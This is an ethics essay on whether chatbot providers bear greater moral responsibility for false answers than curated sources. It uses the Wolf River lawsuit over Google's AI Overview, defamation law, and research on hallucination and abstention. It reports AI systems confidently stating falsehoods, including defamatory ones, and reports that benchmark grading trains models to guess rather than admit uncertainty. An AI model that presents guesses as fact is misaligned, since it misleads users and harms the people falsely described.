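# Designed-in error tolerance and a provider's moral responsibility for falsehoods

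## Curated sources, chatbots and kinds of responsibility

Designed-in error tolerance is the practice of releasing a product whose makers expect some of its output to be wrong. The leading case is the chatbot, which composes answers with a language model, a statistical system that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Its provider, the company that builds it and offers it to the public, knows before release that some answers will be false, but not which ones. Encyclopedias and newspapers also publish falsehoods, but their editors try to keep each one out. This difference raises the ethical question of whether it changes a provider's moral responsibility for false answers, in degree or in kind. Judges have begun to face a legal version of that question.

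The word "chatbot" covers ChatGPT, its rivals and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. A business that offers such a system to its own customers is a deployer, as Air Canada was when its support chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares.

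### How a curated source goes wrong

In a curated source, somebody selects or checks each item before publication. For a newspaper report of a lawsuit, a reporter reads the court filing and writes the story, an editor reads the story, and perhaps a lawyer checks the names. The paper prints a falsehood when all of them miss it. The reporter may copy a name from the wrong line and the editor trust the reporter, or the filing itself may be wrong. On Wikipedia, a volunteer's edit can go live before anyone else has read it, but a person still chose to write that sentence.

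Such errors are traceable. Every reader sees the same wrong sentence, an identifiable person approved it, and correcting the sentence removes the error.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot composes its sentences as it answers, so there is no stock of finished sentences to check beforehand. Its language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The next token is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. If it drew "all", the most probable next token is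 "the", at 0.77. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the text or the text reaches a maximum length.

The program answers a question by running the same loop, starting from the question. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next token is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin". The answer is true because the training text made those words likely in that place. The loop has no step that compares the answer with the facts.

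In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. A date in the right format was a very likely continuation, but the training text gave the model no good basis for choosing one date over another.

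Removing the randomness from a model's output would not guarantee correct answers. Providers can reduce that randomness through a setting called temperature, and at a temperature of zero, according to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the program always selects the most likely token. That would tend to give Kalai one date instead of three, but the date could still be wrong. Shao attributes hallucinations to next-token prediction itself and expects them to continue as long as models use it. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because human speakers also produce one word at a time and their own proof does not depend on word-by-word prediction. They prove that a model fitted to the general distribution of language will make errors even if its training text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern that a learner could pick up. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, for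 example, and the name gives no clue to which is right. Their account is better supported, but it concerns the model after its first stage of training. How far a provider can then reduce the error rate, and with what trade-offs, is a separate question.

Many chatbots now fetch documents before they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds web pages that match the question, adds them to the prompt and generates its answer from the enlarged text. The model still produces that answer by sampling, and Sadeddine and colleagues warn that it may credit a source with claims the source does not contain. Providers also run automatic filters over the output, but usually no person reads an answer before the user does.

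### The word "hallucination"

Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, while others use the word for any output that lacks a basis in the training data or the prompt. An output can meet one definition but not the other. Shao describes a case from February 2025 in which an AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. The answer was false, so it meets the first definition, but it was based on a real web page, so it would not meet the second.

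Quite a few writers dislike the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, and *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports the complaint that the term makes sense only for someone who believes that language models perceive. One popular replacement is "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that a patient produces with no wish to deceive. It has much the same problem, since, as *Confabulation* (2024) concedes, both words come from psychiatry and liken the system to a human being. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), which collects the alternatives, favors plainer ones such as "fact fabrication". The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word presents ordinary errors as quirks of the machine. Her objection bears more directly on responsibility, because readers who accept that picture may think less about the people who decided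 to release the system.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in a narrower, technical sense to mean a wrong answer that persists however the user rewords the prompt or the operator changes the settings. The paper contrasts it with "semantic illusion", an error that occurs even though the model has the relevant information. The distinction matters in practice because a better prompt or a second pass over the same material might catch a semantic illusion.

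### One question, three kinds of source

Google displayed a false claim that the Minnesota Attorney General had sued Wolf River Electric, a company that installs solar panels in Minnesota. The claim led to a lawsuit, and we can use the record of that dispute to examine what happens when someone looks for the answer in an encyclopedia, a list of links or a chatbot.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office press release *Attorney General Ellison sues solar-panel sales companies, lenders for defrauding Minnesota homeowners* (2022) names ten defendants: four sales companies, three of their executives and three lenders. Wolf River is not among them. If an encyclopedia contributor writing about solar sales in the state had mistakenly included Wolf River, the contributor could have caught the error by rechecking the release. An editor who asked for a source could also have caught it in a minute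 or two, before any reader saw the entry.

A search engine that lists links sends users to answers written by others. Someone who searches for Wolf River Electric and the word "lawsuit" might see a headline from KROC News, a local outlet, about the Attorney General suing four solar sales companies. KROC's staff could check the story before publishing it, and the user can open it and see that Wolf River is not one of the four. A user who reads only the headline may draw the wrong conclusion, but the user, not the search engine, has drawn it. This helps explain why search engines have had some protection from defamation claims, as the security association ASIS International (2026) notes. Rankings and suggestions can still influence users. Google's search box, for example, suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

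In its complaint *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC*, Wolf River Electric (2025) reproduces text from an AI Overview that its employees found in September 2024, including the claim that "Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". Four sources appeared beside it: an article in the Minnesota Star Tribune, a customer review on Angie's List, the Attorney General's release and the KROC story. The company says that none of the four supports the claim and that the last two never mention Wolf River.

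The Overview described high-pressure selling, binding contracts that homeowners had not understood, and promises that electricity bills would stop. The Attorney General's release contains all of these allegations, but against other firms. The system most likely attached them to the name in the user's query. This is close to a semantic illusion, because a page that the Overview cited had the correct list of defendants.

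A program could have checked the answer by comparing the company it named with those named on the cited pages, and would have found no match on two of the four. The user could have opened the links, as with an ordinary search, and Google could act once the firm complained. But nobody at Google would ordinarily have read the sentence before a potential customer did. There was also more than one version of it. A differently worded search brought up a version in which the Attorney General had sued Wolf River in 2022 along with other companies, and another described the installer as a "solar lending" company, which it is not.

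An encyclopedia's own care does not protect against this. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over statements about him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google told users he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article did not say so.

### Four senses of responsibility

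Google could be responsible for the Wolf River statement in several senses. Causal responsibility means having brought about the harm. Moral blame is criticism that someone deserves for acting badly, and it depends on what that person knew, intended and could have done instead. Responsibility can also be a duty to answer for a harm and repair it by explaining what happened, correcting the record and perhaps compensating the victim. Legal liability is what a court will order under the law of a particular place.

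A party can bear some of these kinds of responsibility for an event without bearing the others. Suppose the Attorney General's staff had listed a firm in the release by mistake, a newspaper had reported the release accurately, and customers who read the report had cancelled their contracts with the firm. The newspaper would be part of the cause, but it would not deserve blame, because it relied on an official document that it had no reason to doubt. It would still owe the firm a prompt correction once it learned of the mistake. It would probably not owe damages, because many American states protect a fair and accurate report of an official document.

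In the real dispute, the causal claim is fairly concrete. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer ended a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even after Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer it was false. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* quotes Google as saying that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it "acted quickly to fix it". A company can say this without conceding any blame. The fix was also incomplete, as PPC Land reports that a search on November 11, 2025 still returned the claim about a lawsuit. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a filing deadline. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable.

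That leaves blame, which depends on the state of mind of the people who built and released the system. Neither the cancelled contracts nor the attempted repair can settle whether those people are to blame.

### From intention to accident

Moral philosophers and lawyers often rank states of mind from most to least blameworthy. Suppose the owner of a website publishes the false statement that the state has sued a local firm. She acts with intention if she publishes it to deceive her readers or ruin the firm. She acts with knowledge if she knows it is false and publishes it anyway, say for the advertising revenue, without caring whether the firm suffers. She is reckless if she realizes it may well be false and publishes it without checking. She is negligent if the possibility never occurs to her but a reasonable publisher would have checked. The false statement is a faultless accident if she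 took all the care a reasonable publisher would take.

Defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, uses several of these rungs. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling, let an activist's suit over Google's chatbots proceed without deciding whether Google was liable. It quotes Tennessee's rule that a plaintiff must show knowledge, reckless disregard for the truth, or negligence in failing to ascertain it. Public figures everywhere in the United States must meet a higher standard, which the Supreme Court named "actual malice". It requires knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was, but not ill will.

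So a negligent falsehood about a private contractor can lead to damages where the same falsehood about a celebrity would not. The usual reason for the rule is to leave room for public debate. It was not meant to measure how badly the speaker behaved, so a provider that escapes liability under it may still deserve blame.

A chatbot provider is hard to place on the ladder. The website owner had one statement in front of her, whereas Google's engineers had presumably never heard of Wolf River. If we judge only the sentence about that firm, negligence seems to be the most anyone could charge them with. But they also released a system that would answer an enormous number of questions, and they knew before anyone used it that some of its answers would be false.

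## The argument for a moral difference, premise by premise

The case for blaming a provider more heavily than a careful editor rests on the decision to release the chatbot, whatever any one answer contains. Several writers defend parts of this case. As a single argument, it runs as follows:

1. When the provider releases the chatbot, it knows that some of the answers will be false.
2. The share of false answers depends on the provider's design choices, and the provider could lower it at a cost.
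3. The answers come in a form that invites people to rely on them.
4. Producing falsehoods knowingly and avoidably, in a form that invites reliance, is graver than trying to exclude each falsehood and sometimes failing.
5. Therefore the provider is more to blame for its false answers than an imperfect curator is for its false entries.

### What each premise contributes

Providers themselves supply the evidence for premise 1. Santa Clara University's *Certainly, Here Is a Blog Post* points out that the first limitation OpenAI listed when it announced ChatGPT was that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

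*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, supports premise 2 by describing chatbot falsehoods as "an effect of design choices", since providers weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, profitability and other goals. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. But premise 2 is too easy to satisfy as it stands. A provider can always avoid false answers by releasing nothing, just as a newspaper can by closing. "Avoidable" has to mean avoidable through sacrifices the provider ought to have made, so the premise already contains a moral judgment.

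Premise 3 excludes fiction from the argument. If a user asks for a short story in which the state sues a solar installer, the chatbot writes falsehoods that nobody mistakes for a report. But Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) write in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that false answers to factual questions "read just like the true ones", complete with invented quotations from reputable publications.

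The moral conclusion depends mostly on premise 4. Untangled's *AI isn't 'hallucinating.' We are* defends a similar claim using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a reckless person as someone who foresees that harm is likely and does nothing to prevent it. A provider that has measured its error rate does foresee false answers. But the large providers do a good deal to reduce errors and then stop, and Feinberg's definition does not determine how much blame they deserve for stopping there.

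*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) also gives some reason to distrust the intuition behind premise 4. Viscusi presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with cases about risky corporate decisions. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. A company that placed a higher value on safety in its calculations faced larger awards, because the jurors used its figure as a starting point. Viscusi thinks that liability should depend on whether the company made the right decision, and that doing the analysis should not itself count as reckless.

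Suppose two providers release chatbots with the same error rate, but only one measured it beforehand. "Knowingly" is a better description of the provider that measured it, but it would be odd to blame that provider more than the one that chose not to. Premise 4 is more plausible if "knowingly" also covers what a provider would have learned from an obvious test. Most of the difference between the two sides of the comparison then depends on "avoidably".

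### The parity objection

The parity objection is that editors and publishers are in the same position. Suppose the publisher of an encyclopedia with 50,000 entries expects, judging by past corrections, that about 1,000 of them will contain a false statement. A second checker for every entry would halve that number but double the checking budget. The publisher decides against it, prints the volumes and advertises them as a work that families and schools can trust.

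This publisher knew that some entries would be false, could have reduced the number at a cost, and invited readers to rely on all of them. Premises 1 to 3 apply to the publisher as much as to the provider. If premise 4 is true, the publisher has also done the more serious thing. The conclusion compares providers with a curator who does everything possible to exclude errors, but few real curators do.

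American law has long accepted that publishers will make some errors. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that introduced the actual malice standard, the Supreme Court wrote that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate" and that speech needs "breathing space". The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains that the Court feared ruinous damages would lead people to censor themselves. That concern does not morally excuse a publisher who checks too little.

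The law professor Jane Bambauer, introducing her work on negligent AI speech in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* post on The Volokh Conspiracy, writes that careless speech "has always existed on a very large scale". On her account, AI means that a few rich companies will supply much of the careless speech that used to come from millions of separate speakers. One company's decision can therefore affect far more people than one editor's. This affects the total harm the decision does, but it does not make a single false answer worse than a single false entry.

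The publisher's similar decision does not by itself excuse the provider. If the publisher should have paid for the second checker, both companies are at fault. If the publisher's decision was reasonable, premise 4 needs narrower wording, because it implies that ordinary publishing is wrong. In either case, the objection supports judging similar decisions by the same standard.

### Failure by the rules, or the system running as built

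The best reply to parity is that the two kinds of falsehood come about differently. An encyclopedia has a procedure for keeping false statements out, so a wrong name in an entry means the procedure has failed at its purpose. But when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, nothing had malfunctioned. It went through the same steps as a chatbot that correctly names Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*.

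Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that a false answer from ChatGPT is not a failed attempt to represent the world, because the program never makes such an attempt. Untangled agrees that making things up is what a generative model does. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making the builders and users of language models accountable, notes that engineers cannot find and patch these errors as they would an ordinary bug.

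Philosophers of technology disagree about whether software can malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero separate "dysfunction", in which an artifact fails to do its job, from "misfunction", in which it does the job but has unwanted side effects. They argue that software, considered as a design, cannot dysfunction and can misfunction only in a limited sense. If that holds for chatbots, a false answer can be traced to the people who chose the design. *Can't Software Malfunction* disputes the general claim. It argues that software has become too complex for engineers to find every fault, and that so many people take part in creating and running it that its performance can vary without any design error. On this view, the phrase "running as built" exaggerates how much control a provider has.

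A more damaging problem is that the reply describes a bare language model, while providers sell a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several additions that can reduce false output, including further training for truthfulness, access to databases, and programs that check individual claims or alert the user to doubtful ones. A false answer that gets past such a check is a failure by the check's own standard. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues that people and language models both generate candidate statements, and that the error occurs at output, when a system issues an unsupported statement as if it had evidence for it. This resembles an editor letting an unsourced sentence through.

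The encyclopedia's procedure also has built-in limits. If the publisher pays for one reading of each entry, and one reading catches most but not all errors, some false entries will appear even when every editor works as instructed.

A narrower version of the reply still holds. Somebody tried to get each encyclopedia entry right. And if a provider's training rewards guessing, it encourages some falsehoods, whereas a small checking budget only lets them through. An encyclopedia that paid its contributors extra for bluffing would deserve more blame than one with too few checkers. But providers can change what their training rewards, so the complaint about training applies to particular providers and not to chatbots in general.

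### Four suppliers with the same error rate

Comparing suppliers with the same error rate helps show which difference matters. Four hypothetical suppliers each give 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them false.

| Supplier | Why 2% of its answers are false | Could it have had fewer at a reasonable cost? | Did a person try to get each answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful encyclopedia | Two people check every entry and still miss some errors | No | Yes |
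| Encyclopedia after cuts | The owner dismissed the second checker to save money, and the rate rose from 1% | Yes | Yes, with less help |
| Tuned chatbot | The provider could have paid to reach 1% and stopped at 2% | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that marks doubt | The provider also stopped at 2%, but the system flags answers that are likely to be wrong | Yes | No |

The two encyclopedias should be grouped together if the moral difference depends on whether someone tried to exclude each error. But if it depends on whether the supplier chose its errors, the encyclopedia that made cuts should be grouped with the tuned chatbot.

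The second grouping seems right. The encyclopedia's owner and the chatbot's provider each accepted 1,000 extra false answers to save money, and it is hard to see why the owner deserves less blame. The remaining checker deserves credit for trying to catch every error, but the owner does not. The checker's effort may even help the owner escape notice. Untangled borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. An overworked checker at a publishing house could take the blame in much the same way.

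Someone might still think the tuned chatbot is worse because of how it treats the people its answers are about. If the encyclopedia wrongly reports that the state has sued Wolf River, at least one person read the sentence and could have noticed the mistake, whereas nobody read the chatbot's answer before it appeared. Whether this matters depends on what Wolf River was owed. If every firm is owed only a low risk of false accusation, the two suppliers treated Wolf River equally, since their error rates are the same. But if a firm is owed having a person check any accusation before it appears, the chatbot's supplier wronged Wolf River, and would have done so even if its error rate had been much lower.

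To test that second view, suppose instead that the tuned chatbot's provider has done everything feasible and 2% of the answers are still false. For routine facts, such as the year a bridge opened, this provider seems no more blameworthy than the careful encyclopedia. For an accusation of fraud, many people would still expect somebody to have read it first. So the first reply to parity probably has some force for damaging claims about named people and firms, but little elsewhere.

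The chatbot that marks doubt shows why it matters whether users can tell which answers are likely to be false, which an error rate does not measure. Suppose it flags 10,000 of its 100,000 answers, and the flagged answers include 1,500 of the 2,000 false ones. The other 90,000 answers contain 500 falsehoods, or one in 180. One in 50 of the tuned chatbot's answers is false, and its users cannot tell which. The flags weaken premise 3 for the answers most likely to be wrong, because users can see where not to rely on the system. A general notice that any answer may be mistaken does not give them that information. The provider of the marking chatbot therefore seems less blameworthy than the owner who dismissed the second checker, even though no person read the chatbot's answers. The flags help Wolf River less, because it still suffers if a customer ignores one.

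### Four possible verdicts

**Graver.** Wachter and colleagues come close to the argument's conclusion. They call language models "incidental truth tellers", meaning that true answers are a by-product of systems that providers have built to be convincing and helpful. They also contrast providers' advertising with their disclaimers. Microsoft, for instance, compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant while warning that its responses might sound convincing but be inaccurate. They propose a legal duty on providers to reduce "careless speech", which is different from ranking providers below editors. That ranking would hold only if providers left more error in place than curators do when both could reasonably remove it, or trained their systems in ways that encourage error. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, and the answer could differ between providers.

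In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, the philosopher Boyd (2026) discusses a German ruling that held Google liable after its AI summaries falsely described two publishers as scams. Google had argued that its notice about possible mistakes was enough. Boyd compares Google to a friend who confidently gives wrong directions to a restaurant but adds, "I'm only human". The friend still owes an apology, and perhaps a dinner to make up for the mistake.

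Writers on law and policy reach similar views by asking how a person would be treated for giving the same answer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* suggests holding a provider responsible where a human doctor, lawyer or therapist would be guilty of malpractice. The media lawyer Bernie Rhodes, quoted in The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*, says that generative AI produces content just as traditional media do, so "the rules are the same". Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects the First Amendment to protect AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exception for defamation.

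These writers mostly defend an equal standard, which need not lead to equal blame. Two drivers are subject to the same speed limit even if only one of them breaks it. Equal blame would also require the provider and the curator to have taken comparable care, given what each could have done.

Two papers would make the provider's responsibility lighter. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for some human failings. They would require providers to warn users how common hallucinations are, and to keep search records for a limited time so that victims can prove harm. A provider that did both would count as a distributor of information, as bookshops traditionally do, and would face less liability than a publisher. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and places the duty to check output "entirely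 with human users and institutions", although "institutions" could include the provider.

A court has already given weight to a provider's candor about errors and its efforts to reduce them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. The only person who received the statement doubted it from the start. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court held that OpenAI's work to reduce hallucinations and its extensive warnings ruled out a finding that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

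Admitting that a system makes errors lightens the provider's moral blame as well only if the admission helps somebody avoid the harm. The user must be able to check the answer without undue effort, and the warning must reach the person at risk. Neither Wolf River nor the two German publishers had agreed to rely on anything, so this defense is much weaker against their complaints than against a user's.

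The remaining possibility is a difference in kind, where a provider is responsible for a policy and an editor for an individual item. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare a chatbot that defames someone to "a defectively designed product" rather than a careless journalist. They reason that the law expects a journalist to investigate before publishing, and a language model does not work that way. They would therefore ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering output, and testing and updating the system. In their view, a warning does not excuse a failure to do these things. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly holds developers responsible for their foundational design choices, but holds no single party responsible for an output.

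A company responsible only for its policy may in practice answer for nothing. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) observes that no one involved controls a particular output in a particular situation, so each party can point to the system's complexity and pass the blame along. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that software developers might avoid responsibility by blaming "bugs".

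This verdict requires that the provider made no decision about the false statement itself, which is usually true when the chatbot first gives an answer. Policy decisions are not unique to AI, however. The owner who dismissed the second checker also made one, and is responsible for it in the same way as the chatbot's provider. The difference is that a publishing house also has an editor who is responsible for the entry, while a provider usually has nobody in that position until someone complains. Once Wolf River had told Google about the false claim about a lawsuit, Google had to decide what to do about a particular statement, much as an editor would.

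## Chosen error and residual error

According to premise 2, the share of false answers depends on a provider's design choices, and the provider could lower it by giving something up. This is true of only some errors. A chosen error is one that the provider could have removed by giving something up but decided to accept. A residual error would remain even if the provider did everything feasible to remove it. Only chosen errors support the argument for a moral difference, so their share of a chatbot's errors matters.

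### Why training leaves errors on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of sorting a set of statements, half true and half random errors. A language model can sort them by the probability it assigns to each, counting those above a fixed cutoff as valid and the rest as errors. The proof shows that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it sorts, less two corrections that are small in cases such as statements about people's birthdays.

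A model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will write some false ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model cannot recognize a correct one that its training text left out.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing in this way using a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. There is then about a 20% chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she has never caught. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, many others probably never appear, and a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text repeats it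 many times.

Repetition in the training data does not always prevent errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models have often invented references, even though the web usually mentions a book or article in several places. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such information, and that a database of titles would be more reliable. If so, a provider could avoid many invented references by having the system look titles up, and the avoidable ones it leaves in place to save the trouble are chosen errors.

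Some researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable, which would make at least part of it residual. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, summarizes a set of theorems to this effect. The proof takes an infinite list of models and constructs a set of right answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question. But the theorems define hallucination as any output other than the one right answer, so "I don't know" would count too. They show that no model could answer every conceivable question correctly, but not that a model has to state falsehoods.

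Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They describe a program that uses a database and a calculator to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is or what 3 plus 8 equals, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it as a chatbot.

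The theory also leaves out falsehoods copied from the source texts. This is because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, the earlier framework on which Kalai and colleagues built defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to those texts. Providers have to deal with copied falsehoods by other means, such as choosing better sources.

### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, providers train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive this stage because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Students guess on multiple-choice exams for the same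 reason when there is no penalty for mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The instructions for the tenth, WildBench, could lead a grader to score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

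Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they published this account in 2025, and it attributes much of the responsibility to leaderboards that the whole industry uses. A provider that trained its model to abstain might slip down those leaderboards while its rivals kept guessing, but premise 2 already allows for some disadvantage. Kalai and colleagues also note in the 2026 paper that OpenAI's own published guidance for its models ranks abstaining above answering wrongly, whereas most benchmarks treat the two as equal.

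### A rule for when to answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold in the test question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a probability such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% gives 3, and a threshold of 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as the 2026 paper has it.)

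To see why this penalty fits the threshold, let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. The model gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is better than abstaining when this expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2, so abstaining is better.

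Suppose a chatbot is asked 1,000 questions. It is 98% confident in its answers to 700 of them, 70% confident in 200 and 40% confident in 100. Assume its confidence is accurate, so that 98% of the answers in the first group are right, 70% in the second and 40% in the third. The provider could let it give every answer or only those that meet a confidence threshold.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
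|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 866 | 134 | 0 | 866 | 732 | 464 |
| Answer above 50% | 826 | 74 | 100 | 826 | 752 | 604 |
| Answer above 75% | 686 | 14 | 300 | 686 | 672 | 644 |

Ordinary grading doesn't penalize false answers, so it favors answering everything. With a penalty of 3 points per false answer, the 75% threshold scores 644 points, compared with 464 for answering everything. The model has the same knowledge under every policy, but the provider removes 120 of the 134 false answers by setting the threshold at 75%, so about nine in ten of the errors in this example are chosen.

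The improvement requires 300 refusals, including 180 questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly. As the threshold rises, avoiding each error means losing more right answers. Refusing the 100 questions held at 40% confidence avoids 60 wrong answers and loses 40 right ones. Refusing the 200 held at 70% also avoids 60 wrong answers but loses 140 right ones. The last 14 errors are residual by any sensible standard, because removing them would mean losing 686 right answers and leaving the chatbot with no questions it could answer.

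How far a provider should go to prevent errors depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for an elevator. A provider that lets its chatbot guess at trivia has chosen to allow some errors, but that may be a good choice.

### Abstention in real models

The 2026 paper also tests how much difference abstention makes in practice, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 63.2%. Ordinary grading puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

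Kalai and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini that it would get credit only for correct answers and should make its best guess. Without retraining, its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%. The instruction produced nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional correct one, which is strong evidence that a provider can choose a large part of the error rate.

The paper also tests a simple check on four more powerful models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The paper reports the share of right answers and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can calculate the approximate share of wrong answers.

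| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. It also required three runs of the model instead of one, which costs the provider money and may keep the user waiting. Providers have released stronger models since these tests in February 2026, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off than of current error rates.

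The check left many errors in place, and the models' confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong. When Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero, the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question. The models answered many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold.

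This weakens the lesson of the 1,000 questions. Suppose 100 of the 700 answers given 98% confidence actually have only a 60% chance of being right. The 75% threshold then lets through 52 false answers instead of 14, and raising it to 90% would not catch any of them. Unless the provider has another way to detect these errors, they are residual for now.

Even this overconfidence may be partly the provider's doing. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. If further training makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, a provider might be able to prevent this by training differently. Nobody has yet shown how much error that would remove.

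### How often current products are wrong

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test of Google's AI Overviews, a product that the public uses. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a company that offers tools for building AI models, put the SimpleQA questions to Google Search and used other AI models to grade the Overviews. Of 1,609 Overviews written by Gemini 3, about 91% contained the right answer. Only 39% were right and fully supported by the pages they cited, while 52% were right but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support.

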